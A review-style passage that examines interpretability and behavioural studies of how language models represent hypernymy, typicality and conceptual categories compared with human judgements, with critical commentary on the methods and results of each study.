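A person who learns that birds have some unfamiliar hormone will probably infer that robins have it too. This is called property inheritance, and researchers can use it to test whether a model uses hypernymy without asking the model about categories directly. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested models with questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The word "daxable" is invented, so the models can't have learned from their training text which animals are daxable.

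A model could answer using the taxonomic relation between robins and birds, or just their similarity. To distinguish these possibilities, Rodriguez and colleagues combined 2,016 taxonomic pairs with an equal number of false ones. For each category, half the false nouns were the non-members most similar to it and half were the least similar.

They measured similarity with two sets of vectors. One set came from a language model and represented each noun in a particular sense. The other, SPoSE, was fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. In SPoSE, a bee is more similar to the category of birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). A model that relied on this similarity would be more likely to extend a property of birds to bees than to penguins.

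#### What the models answered

Two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, a Mistral model and Llama 3 8B answered the questions. They were right on 79 to 85 per cent of the questions about the SPoSE pairs, while guessing would get 50 per cent right. When the property stayed the same, they nearly always did better than a habit of saying yes would explain, because they mostly said no when the question changed the property (for example, from "birds are daxable" to "robins have feps").

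Similarity also affected the answers. SPoSE similarity correlated with the probability of answering yes at between 0.59 and 0.68. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because Rodriguez and colleagues represented each category by the average of its members' vectors, which makes members similar to their category. Better evidence is that, within the true pairs and within the false pairs, the models were more likely to answer yes when the nouns were more similar. On average, they still favoured yes for true pairs with low similarity. They seldom favoured yes for false pairs with high similarity, except for Llama with the SPoSE pairs.

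#### Swapping part of a state

For the intervention, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a new set of axes for the model's hidden states and swaps only the values along some of them. A swap succeeds if the answer then matches the source's taxonomic relation. For example, if the base asks about birds and orchids and the source asks about birds and robins, the answer should change from no to yes.

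Because the method learns which axes to swap, it could create an effect that the model doesn't normally have, much as a large probe can memorise its labels. As a control, the team repeated the training with "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". Success was always lower with these words, so the method was picking up something about the task.

Swaps had little effect at the first noun and worked best around the last token of the second noun, in the middle layers. This is expected in a left-to-right model, since the state at "birds" can't reflect a noun that comes later.

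The team trained the swaps on a balanced mixture of pairs and then tested them on pairs where similarity and taxonomy conflict, such as bird–penguin and bird–bee. These are the best results for each model with the SPoSE pairs:

| Model | Correct answers, no swap | Successful swaps, all kinds of pair | Successful swaps, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
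| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations entangle taxonomy with similarity. The drop supports this, but the figures in the last column are also evidence for taxonomy. In the conflicting set, the members of each category are less similar to it than the non-members are, and the two groups are equal in size by design. A rule that accepted every pair above some threshold of SPoSE similarity could therefore get at most half of these pairs right, and the swaps did better. With the text-based measure, success on conflicting pairs was higher still, at 0.81 to 0.85. Neither similarity measure alone can explain the results, though a mixture of the two might explain more.

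The swaps may have transferred the answer instead of the relation, because the right answer was yes whenever the pair was taxonomic and no whenever it wasn't. The first two columns are also almost the same, as we would expect if each swap transferred the model's tendency to answer yes or no, including its mistakes. The questions with mismatched properties could settle this. In "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins have feps?", the pair is taxonomic but the answer should be no. If a state from that question still made the model answer yes to a question about another pair, the swap would be transferring the relation.

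### Adding and removing sparse features

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is hard to interpret because each number contributes to many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the state as a combination of many more features, only a few of which are active at a time:

hidden state ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of a feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Most f values are zero for any given input. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something recognisable, so an experimenter can edit one property without disturbing the others.

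*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* used autoencoders with 32,768 features to look for the ones that matter for hypernymy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the experimenters trained a linear probe on the features and selected the 256 with the largest weights for hypernymy, less than 1 per cent of the total. They then made two kinds of edit:

1. They added the selected features to random word pairs. The share that the probe labelled as hypernymy rose by a net 69 percentage points.
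2. They set the selected features to zero in hypernymy pairs. In 35 per cent of all these pairs, the probe had given the right label before the edit and gave another one afterwards.

In this test, the probe could output only the four relations, so it could not label a pair as random. The effects were much smaller in the other models. Adding features had a net effect of 25 points in Pythia-70M and 9 points in GPT-2.

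The experimenters infer from the difference between 69 and 35 that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, so that when some features are removed, others still encode the relation. This is plausible, but the two percentages have different baselines. The first edit began with random pairs, and the probe can't have labelled many of them as hypernymy beforehand if the net change was 69 points. The second percentage counts the pairs whose correct labels were lost after the edit, as a share of all the hypernymy pairs. Unless the probe had labelled every hypernymy pair correctly before the edit, it must therefore have lost more than 35 per cent of its correct labels.

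#### An effect on the probe

Both figures measure changes in the probe's labels, not in Llama's answers.

The experimenters chose the features with the largest weights in the linear probe, which are the ones whose edits change its score most, so some effect on the probe was almost inevitable. If a feature has a weight of 2 and an edit raises its activity by 3, the score rises by 6, even if Llama doesn't use that feature at all.

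As a control, the experimenters edited the same number of randomly chosen features, which produced less than 10 per cent of the effect. Random features mostly have smaller weights, so this result also largely follows from the arithmetic. A more informative control would be to train a probe on meaningless labels and edit its strongest features. If that probe's labels changed just as often, we could conclude little about hypernymy from the 69 per cent.

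To test whether Llama uses the relation, one would make the same edits and then measure the probability it gives to "bird" after "A raven is a kind of". The edits in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* changed the models' own predictions, so they are better evidence of use, although many of the items were places and people.

### Comparing the inside with the answers

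If a model uses a general representation of hypernymy, small changes in wording shouldn't affect its answers much. For example, a model that classifies "car" as a kind of vehicle when the nouns are singular should also do so when they are plural.

Ravichander and colleagues gave BERT 576 sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and their plural versions, such as "Robins are ___". They took the most probable of nine categories as BERT's answer. They also tested BERT with only the noun and a blank. They tested word2vec too, taking the category with the vector closest to the noun's as its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

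| Method | Singular | Plural | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest category | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| word2vec | 60.6 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| BERT, noun and blank only | 30.6 | 39.8 | 20.7 |
| BERT, full sentence | 67.5 | 44.1 | 36.6 |

BERT's score of 67.5 per cent in the singular greatly overstates how well it did. It gave the right category in both the singular and the plural only 36.6 per cent of the time, and for cars it preferred "trees" to "vehicles" in the plural. In the plural, BERT scored only about 4 points higher with the full sentence than with the bare noun. The word2vec vectors, which contain only word statistics, scored higher than BERT in the plural and on getting both forms right.

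BERT had scored 100 per cent in the singular on an earlier set of only 18 sentences, so the larger set was worth making. The researchers also tested BERT on 186 sentences from Wikipedia, in which it had to replace a noun with its category. It was right 73.7 per cent of the time. But it got the singular, plural and Wikipedia versions all correct for only a third of the nouns that had a Wikipedia sentence.

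Some of BERT's success probably came from memorised phrases. Its accuracy was 78.3 per cent on pairs that occur in Wikipedia in the form "a robin is a bird", compared with 67.5 per cent overall. These pairs may also be easier for other reasons, such as being more familiar, so the gap doesn't prove that BERT had memorised them.

The same team's probe had sorted true pairs from false ones with 92.8 per cent accuracy when its training data included the categories. This score isn't comparable with BERT's, because the probe chose between two answers and BERT chose among nine. But the probe shows that BERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about these nine categories, which BERT evidently doesn't use reliably when it fills in the blank.

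#### The wording of the question

A model can also answer wrongly because of how the question is worded. *Analyzing BERT’s Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček, 2021) tested several wordings on 863 nouns, allowing any word in BERT’s vocabulary as an answer. "An apple is a type of ___" produced the expected category 16 per cent of the time, and "An apple is a ___" 30 per cent. Naming a second member of the category ("So is a pear") raised the score to 52 per cent, and ignoring answers that repeated the noun raised it to 57 per cent.

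Some of BERT's mistakes have little to do with categories. A prompt with the article "a" makes it hard to answer "animal", which needs "an". With the wording "a ___, such as Minneapolis", BERT often answered "few", presumably because phrases like "a few, such as" are common. When Hanna and Mareček checked 100 of the supposed errors for the "such as" wording, 35 were correct, including "felony" for embezzlement. A low score on one wording is therefore weak evidence that BERT lacks the relation. Hanna and Mareček also don't claim that high scores show understanding, since their method can't distinguish understanding from memorisation.

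### The same knowledge, used differently

Newer models do much better on direct questions about categories, but they can still differ in how well they apply the answers. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven text-only models with versions of the same models that developers had further trained with images. The models had roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters and came from families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

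The researchers took a set of questions about photographs and replaced each photograph with a written description, even for models that could process images. They then replaced a noun in the question with one of its hypernyms. If the description mentions a dog on a surfboard, the question might ask whether there is a mammal in the scene. To answer correctly, a model has to recognise that dogs are mammals, which the description doesn't state.

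#### Scoring a whole chain

*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) tests small Qwen3 models on hypernyms with 2,040 positive questions and 14,863 negative ones. A model that always answered no would be right 88 per cent of the time, so a test like this needs a stricter score than plain accuracy.

Qin and colleagues avoided this by giving credit only if a model answered a question correctly and also answered four versions with wrong categories. Their strictest measure, hierarchical consistency, requires this at every level of a chain, such as dog, canine, mammal, vertebrate and animal. That makes 25 answers. If a model got each one right with a probability of 0.95, and its errors were independent, it would pass at one level 77 per cent of the time but complete the whole chain only 28 per cent of the time:

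0.95⁵ = 0.77

0.95²⁵ = 0.28

A low score on this measure can therefore come from either a few scattered errors or a badly organised hierarchy. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) proposes two more gradual measures of how inconsistent a model's plausibility judgements are along a chain of hypernyms.

#### Where the twins differ

In six of the seven pairs, the model trained with images did better than its text-only counterpart. The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which did worse than Vicuna. To check whether the image-trained models had memorised answers to the original questions, the researchers removed the descriptions, and most of the models fell to about chance. Five of the seven image-trained models were also substantially better than their counterparts on the invented-property questions from Rodriguez and colleagues.

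When Qin and colleagues tested knowledge of categories directly, with questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?", most models did about as well as their image-trained versions. Llama 3.1 was the exception. For the other models, this result counts against the obvious explanation that training on images had taught them more about categories.

The twins' output vectors were also nearly the same. The researchers used the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed to calculate the similarities between concepts in each model. The correlations between twins were 0.95 or higher, and both twins had correlations of about 0.4 with WordNet.

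The differences appeared when the models processed a description and a question together. For one pair of Qwen2.5 models, the researchers compared the hidden state at "dog" in the description with the state at the category in the question. In most layers, a closer match to the true category than to the wrong ones predicted success better in the image-trained model than in its twin. A simple classifier also separated questions about true categories from questions about false ones better in the image-trained model. The researchers gave the classifier only questions whose right answer was no, so it can't have been detecting the right answer, which was a possibility in the swaps by Rodriguez and colleagues.

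Qin and colleagues conclude that training with images improves how a model uses its taxonomic knowledge more than it changes the knowledge itself. The behavioural results fit this well, but the image-trained models had also read additional text, so it is less clear that images caused the improvement. They also found that the image-trained Qwen model was more accurate for categories whose members look alike. The estimated effect was 0.52, compared with 0.23 for its text-only counterpart, but the standard errors were 0.19 and 0.17 respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

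They also acknowledge that none of this shows that the differences in the hidden states cause the differences in the answers. Swapping states between the twins could test whether they do. If copying the state at "mammal" from the image-trained Qwen model into the text-only one made the text-only model answer more questions correctly, and copying in the other direction made the image-trained model answer fewer correctly, the state would be contributing to the advantage. The copied state might not suit the other model's later layers, so the experimenter should first check that swaps on unrelated questions don't reduce accuracy.

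## Comparing the model's categories with people's

Regneri and colleagues took their true pairs from lists that people had written, but they used the lists only for test items and labels, so their result is not a comparison with people. A probe that labels robin–bird and penguin–bird as taxonomic is right both times, even if the model's hidden states have nothing in common with the way people think about birds.

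People's categories are graded. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record this difference. To compare a model with people, an experimenter needs graded human judgements of the same items, such as how typical a member is, how similar two nouns are, or how specific a noun is. *Word Ladders* (2024) describes how to get specificity scores from people instead of from WordNet, by showing them four nouns at a time and asking which is the most general and which is the least.

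A model can differ from people without being wrong. A penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, so a model could represent hypernymy perfectly without showing any effect of typicality.

### Two tables of distances

A person's rating is a single number and a hidden state is a list of thousands, so they can't be compared directly. Representational similarity analysis gets around this by comparing the distances between items. Suppose we have these distances for "raven", "crow" and "hammer":

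| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| raven–crow | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| raven–hammer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| crow–hammer | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both columns average 0.6. The people's distances differ from that average by −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's by −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation is the sum of the products of these differences, divided by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

r = (0.15 + 0.03 + 0.04) / √(0.38 × 0.14) = 0.95

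The rank correlation, which many studies use instead, is only 0.5, because people put "raven" furthest from "hammer" and the model puts "crow" furthest.

Even the 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because one broad distinction can produce close agreement. A model that only separated birds from tools, with a distance of 0.2 between the birds and 0.8 for the other two pairs, would score 0.99. Like cosine similarity, the method can't test directionality, because the distance between two nouns is the same in either order.

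People don't agree perfectly with each other, which limits how closely any model can match them. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) estimates this limit by splitting the participants into two random groups and comparing them. A model that scores 0.5 is doing well if the two groups correlate at 0.6, but badly if they correlate at 0.95.

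### How much of the agreement is concreteness

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, applied this method to 40 German nouns, some concrete and some abstract. They showed 40 native speakers three nouns at a time and asked which was the least similar to the others. If someone rejects "figure" from a set with "body" and "face", this counts as evidence that "body" and "face" are similar. Forty nouns make 9,880 sets of three, and each participant judged 247, so every set received one judgement. Each pair of nouns occurs in 38 sets, and its similarity is the share of those sets in which people rejected the third noun.

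The participants then rated how concrete each noun was, from 1 to 9. The experimenters used these ratings to make another table, in which the distance between two nouns is the difference between their ratings. For the models, the experimenters used the fixed vector that each word has before the first layer, so the study didn't test the models' answers or their later hidden states. The table below gives the rank correlations.

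| Source of vectors | With people's similarity judgements | With people's concreteness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

People's similarity judgements correlated with their own concreteness ratings at 0.53, even though the similarity task included no mention of concreteness. To test whether concreteness also explains the agreement between people and models, the experimenters trained a regression to predict a word's vector from its concreteness, then subtracted the prediction from the vector. This lowered the correlation between models and people by 20.6 per cent on average, and by 26 per cent for word2vec. Doing the same with word frequency, length or spelling changed the correlation by less than 7.6 per cent.

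Concreteness clearly matters, but about four fifths of the correlation remained after it was removed. For word2vec, the correlation would have fallen from 0.53 to about 0.39. This is hard to reconcile with Iaia and colleagues' conclusion that people and models converge on concreteness "but not on other dimensions". The remaining correlation must come from other aspects of meaning, or from traces of concreteness that a linear method can't remove. The choice of nouns also favoured concreteness. The experimenters grouped a larger pool of nouns by meaning, took the group in which concreteness varied most, and picked 16 of the 40 nouns from its most and least concrete words.

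None of this is evidence about taxonomic level. The experimenters didn't choose nouns whose categories contain one another, and they didn't measure specificity, which is only weakly related to concreteness. A test of level could use nouns like "animal", "bird" and "raven", which differ in level but are all concrete, then remove specificity from the vectors in the same way and check whether the agreement with people falls.

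### Which things belong together

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared models with people on whole categories. Their human data came from classic experiments of the 1970s and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They took vectors for these items from more than 40 models, at the input and at every later layer, and used an algorithm to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the overlap between the clusters and the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

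The average score was about 0.45 for the input vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size. The old word2vec and GloVe vectors did about as well as recent models.

These figures need checking. The paper's appendix lists the scores for the input vectors on each of the three data sets, and none is above 0.30, so they can't average 0.45. The error may be in the appendix, which also gives negative values for a measure that can't be negative.

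Even a perfect score would be little evidence that the model represents hypernymy, because the clusters are unlabeled. If "chair" and "table" end up in the same cluster, the model's vectors for them are similar, but the test doesn't use the word "furniture".

Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, did use category names, at two levels. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses. These are basic-level categories, which belong to 12 broader ones, such as animals, plants and kitchen items. For each basic-level category, the experimenters put up to ten of the answers that came most readily to people into a sentence of the form "... are types of ___". They filled the blank with each candidate category in turn and counted the version to which the model gave the highest probability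 as its answer. This measures the model's behaviour rather than its hidden states.

The eight models picked the right basic-level category 84 to 98 per cent of the time, but the right broader category only 38 to 64 per cent. This is surprising, since there were 187 basic-level categories to choose from and only 12 broader ones. Guessing would be right about 0.5 per cent of the time for basic-level categories and 8 per cent for broader ones.

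Pedrotti and colleagues point out that the examples often contain the answer. The Italian for "Christmas tree" is "abete di Natale", and "abete" means "fir". After a list of several kinds of "abete", a model could assign "abete" a high probability just because the word has been repeated, an advantage that "pianta" (plant) doesn't have. The experimenters could remove this advantage by keeping only examples like "labrador" and "dachshund", which don't contain the word for "dog".

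Nobody gave people the same multiple-choice task, so we don't know how they would have scored. Some of the broader categories, such as furniture and furnishings, are hard to tell apart, and people might confuse them too. The paper concludes that models struggle to build a human-like hierarchy, but this experiment can't establish that without a human score and without the repeated words.

### Which members are typical

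Shani and colleagues also tested typicality. They measured the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and checked whether it was higher for items that people had rated as more typical. These are the rank correlations for four of the sources on the three data sets:

| Source of vectors | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
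| Llama 3.1 8B, input | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best layer for clustering | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| BERT-large, input | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The paper concludes that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss most of their internal structure. Llama's typicality figures are low, but it is unclear exactly what they measure. The captions in the appendix describe a comparison with the centre of the category's cluster instead of with the category's name, so the figures may not involve the hypernym.

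Models match human typicality ratings more closely when experimenters look at their output. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, found moderate effects of typicality in how models handled statements about category membership. Pedrotti and colleagues give the correlations with human ratings as 0.24 to 0.41, and cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's own typicality ratings had correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. These studies used different models and items from those of Shani and colleagues, so the difference in results is only suggestive. Still, a low cosine doesn't show that a model has no information about typicality.

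The Italian study also includes a behavioural test. For each basic-level category, the experimenters took the examples that came most and least readily to people and checked which made the more probable sentence. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model overall, agreed with people 59 per cent of the time when the two examples were close and 70 per cent when they were far apart. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

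The models' answers overlapped even less with people's when the models had to produce examples themselves. The best model, Mistral's Nemo 12B, matched only 24 per cent of people's top five answers. Its list for dogs was closer than most, sharing labradors, German shepherds and golden retrievers with people's top five, but it had beagles and Siberian huskies where people had dachshunds and chihuahuas. A beagle is also a correct answer, so the low overlap partly reflects which examples come up first rather than mistakes about what counts as a dog.

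### Abstract nouns

The McRae norms and the Italian data cover only concrete things. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared 21 models with people on abstract nouns such as "justice". The researchers repeated an experiment in which people listed the properties and situations that a noun brought to mind. They sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and word association. They then checked whether people and models gave each kind of answer for the same nouns.

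The best model's correlation with people, averaged over the four groups, was about 0.37. The researchers estimate that two groups of people would agree at about 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions. Larger models were no closer to people, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

The 0.97 is hard to match because it comes from averages over many people. A single participant, who lists only a few properties per noun, would almost certainly score much lower. The participants also saw German nouns, while the models saw English translations. But a second experiment with other nouns and another set of groups gave similar scores (0.33 for the best model and 0.91 for people), so the translation probably isn't the main cause of the gap.

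The gap was much smaller when the researchers had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to colour, emotion or time. The best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when asked about them, but don't draw on them as people do in free answers.

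Nearly all of this evidence is about behaviour. The researchers also looked inside two Gemma 3 models and found sparse features whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 on most scales. They describe this part as exploratory, and they chose the best-matching features using the same ratings, so the correlations are stronger than they would be on new nouns.

These nouns are abstract in that they name things that are hard to perceive, so the results don't show whether a model's hierarchy for such concepts resembles a person's.

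### Do a model's answers match its hidden states?

Some of these studies measured answers and others measured vectors, so it matters how closely the two agree within one model. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested this on eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with 5,000 common nouns. In one task, they gave the model a noun with 16 others, and it chose the two most closely related to the first. For each noun, 313 trials covered every other noun on the list. In the other, the model produced five associations for a noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times.

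Two nouns counted as similar in behaviour if they led to similar answers. Averaged over models, layers and prompts, these similarities correlated with the cosines between the nouns' hidden states at 0.43 for the choices and 0.18 for the free associations. Even at 0.43, a model's choices account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in its hidden-state similarities (0.43² = 0.18). Those similarities correlated much more strongly, at 0.74, with the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models.

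Part of the mismatch comes from the tasks. Free associations range over so many words that two similar nouns may share few answers, which makes their similarity hard to estimate. The researchers think this is why the choices did better. Chlapanis and colleagues also got closer agreement from a restricted task than from an open one, but they sorted the open answers into four broad groups, so varied wording can't explain the difference between their results in the same way.

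The hidden-state measure has problems too. Schiekiera and colleagues note that the vectors in these models tend to point in similar directions, so the cosine between two nouns can reflect what all words have in common. They subtracted the average vector to reduce this effect. Shani and colleagues do not mention doing this, and it might have changed their typicality results.

A correlation of 0.43 is too low for either measure to stand in for the other. If a model's typicality ratings match people's, its hidden states may still be organised quite differently, and the reverse is also possible. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show which parts of the hidden states produce the choices. Because the model chose related nouns, it could also pick "nest" as easily as "bird" for "raven".

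An experimenter could collect all three kinds of data on the same noun pairs. People would rate how typical robins, ravens and penguins are as birds, the model would answer the same questions, and a probe for hypernymy would score the same pairs. The experimenter should calculate the correlations separately for each category, such as birds or tools, because otherwise differences between categories could produce the agreement. They would also need to check the effect of word frequency, since a robin might get a higher score than a cassowary just because people write about robins more often.
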